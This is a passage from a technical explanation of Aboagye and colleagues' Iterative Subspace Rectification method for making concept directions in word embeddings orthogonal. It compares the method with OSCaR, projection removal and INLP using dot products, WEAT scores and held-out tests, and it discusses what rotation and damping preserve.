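Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization*, found that the two concepts' directions were still not orthogonal when recomputed after OSCaR's rotation. They define a concept by two opposing word lists and take the difference between the lists' means as its direction.

Rotation can fail to separate the two directions because how far a word turns depends on its position, not on which concept it helps to define. If all the words lie far from the origin on the same side, they turn by nearly the same angle, which leaves the angle between two differences nearly unchanged. That angle can even shrink if the words that define $a$ lie near the line along $b$ and therefore turn the most.

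Iterative Subspace Rectification (ISR) changes the point around which OSCaR rotates word vectors. It averages the means of the four word lists, subtracts that average from every word vector, applies OSCaR's rotation and adds the average back. It then recomputes the two directions from the changed vectors and repeats. For gender terms and pleasant or unpleasant words, the dot product of the two directions fell from 0.029 to 0.007 after one round and to 0.000 after three. Repeating OSCaR without centering raised it to 0.128 after one round, 0.340 after three and 0.667 after ten.

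### Three concepts at once

Aboagye and colleagues extended ISR to gender terms, pleasant and unpleasant words, and common first names from the United States and Mexico. Each round works as follows:

1. Compute the means of the six lists and the three difference vectors. Call the two with the smallest dot product $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the remaining one $v_3$.
2. Subtract the average of the six means from every word.
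3. Apply the graded rotation to $v_1$ and $v_2$.
4. Project $v_3$ onto the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$, and apply the graded rotation to $v_3$ and this projection.
5. Add the average back.

The fourth step handles both earlier concepts together. Suppose $v_1$ and $v_2$ are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and $v_3$ is (0.3, 0.4, 0.87). The projection of $v_3$ onto the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ is (0.3, 0.4, 0), which is 60° from $v_3$. Turning $v_3$ 30° further from its projection brings it to (0, 0, 1), at right angles to the plane. Since this rotation also moves words that define $v_1$ and $v_2$, the algorithm has to repeat both rotations in every round rather than finish one pair before starting the next.

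| Pair | Dot product: start | After 5 rounds | After 10 | WEAT: start | After 5 rounds | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender terms and names | 0.0589 | 0.0058 | 0.0004 | 0.180 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Gender terms and pleasantness | 0.0729 | 0.0007 | 0.0000 | 0.334 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Names and pleasantness | 0.1721 | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 1.151 | 0.142 | 0.135 |

The concepts stayed distinct. Aboagye and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting each list in half and running WEAT between the halves. The score is near 2 if, for example, male terms still resemble other male terms more than female ones. After five rounds, the scores were 1.75 for gender, 1.74 for names and 1.86 for pleasantness, all within 0.02 of their starting values.

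Aboagye and colleagues do not divide their dot products by the lengths of the difference vectors, so the results are not cosines. A value of 0.1721 therefore can't be converted into an angle, though 0 does mean a right angle. The names also represent nationality rather than race, and only loosely, since *carmen* and *rosa* are on the American list.

A second experiment comes closest to a test of interference. It replaced the national names with typically male and typically female ones, whose direction has a dot product of 0.82 with the gender-term direction. Between the first and second rounds, the dot product of gender terms and pleasantness rose from 0.019 to 0.042, and their WEAT score from 0.094 to 0.174. So when two of the three concepts overlapped strongly, correcting all three temporarily made another pair worse. Further rounds repaired this but weakened the two overlapping concepts.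 After ten rounds, the split-half score had fallen from 1.77 to 1.10 for the gender terms and from 1.90 to 1.59 for the names.

### What each method preserves

Damping and rotation are reversible, unlike projection removal. The damping matrix, NOT $C$, always has an inverse, and OSCaR's rotation never maps two different word vectors to the same point.

A linear classifier trained on the damped vectors can predict gender exactly as well as before, because it can give a coordinate that shrank to 1.5% of its original size a weight about 65 times larger. Damping changes cosines and distances and makes gender harder to use for a classifier that penalizes large weights, but it does not erase gender in the sense that LEACE does.

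Rotation is meant to preserve gender information. When Aboagye and colleagues applied the split-half test to gender terms, the score was 1.767 in the original embedding, 1.269 after projection removal, 0.553 after INLP and 1.768 after ISR, the rotation method. They point out that orthogonal concepts can each have their own coordinate, so a program that ranks résumés could ignore the gender coordinate and a program that resolves pronouns could use it. But ignoring a coordinate is projection removal, and Gonen and Goldberg could still recover gender clusters from GN-GloVe, which was also designed to keep gender in its own coordinate.

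Rotation can also increase gender components. Across the 50,000 most frequent words, the average size of the component along *he* minus *she* rose from 0.044 to 0.073 after ISR. Aboagye and colleagues do not count this against the method, since *grandma* ought to have a gender component. But most of the 50,000 words do not have gendered meanings as *grandma* does, and larger components leave more gender information that a later program could misuse.

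### Are orthogonal directions independent?

ISR's low WEAT scores are partly built in. If all word vectors have length 1, the top line of the WEAT formula equals

$$(\bar x-\bar y)\cdot(\bar a-\bar b),$$

where the bars mark the means of the two target lists and the two attribute lists. That is the dot product ISR drives to zero. Real vectors differ in length, and WEAT ignores length while ISR's means do not. This explains how names and pleasantness can have a dot product of 0.0000 and a WEAT score of 0.135.

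A fairer test uses words that were not used to fit the rotation. Aboagye and colleagues built lists of 100 words, fitted ISR on a random half of each list, scored the other half, and averaged the scores over ten repetitions.

| Pair | Full lists: before | After ISR | Held-out halves: before | After ISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender terms and pleasantness | 0.334 | 0.009 | 0.331 | 0.087 |
| Gender terms and career or family | 0.846 | 0.012 | 0.908 | 0.373 |
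| Male or female names and career or family | 1.686 | 0.005 | 1.662 | 0.443 |
| Gender terms and male or female names | 1.671 | 0.007 | 1.680 | 1.076 |

On held-out words, ISR removes most of the association in three of the four pairs, but far less than the 97% or more it removes on the words it was fitted to. Halving the lists accounts for some of the gap, because shorter lists give poorer directions.

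Repeated OSCaR does better on some of these held-out tests even though its directions are far from orthogonal, so neither orthogonality nor a low WEAT score guarantees the other. For names and career or family, it reached a WEAT score of 0.036 with a dot product of 0.62. It probably scores low because it damages the concepts themselves, which leaves little association to measure. In a related test, its split-half score for names fell from 1.90 to 1.27.

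A right angle between the gender and pleasantness directions guarantees only that the average male word and the average female word on the lists have the same component along the pleasantness direction. Individual words can still differ. If two female words score 1 and −1 on pleasantness and two male words both score 0, the averages agree, but you can still tell a word's gender from the size of its score. Scores on orthogonal directions can also correlate across the vocabulary, as the earlier four-word example showed.

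Making the directions fully orthogonal, as ISR does, did not improve on OSCaR's partial correction in the test with neutral sentence pairs. The language model RoBERTa answered 32.1% of them correctly without debiasing, 58.8% with OSCaR and 57.8% with ISR.

Rotation is also harder to apply to race and religion, because ISR needs two opposing lists for each concept. Three religions span a plane, and rotating one line in that plane away from gender does not rotate the rest of the plane. Aboagye and colleagues tried a version that uses the first principal component of a single list, such as occupations. It also reached a dot product of 0, but they could not find a clear way to measure how much bias it removed or how much information it kept.
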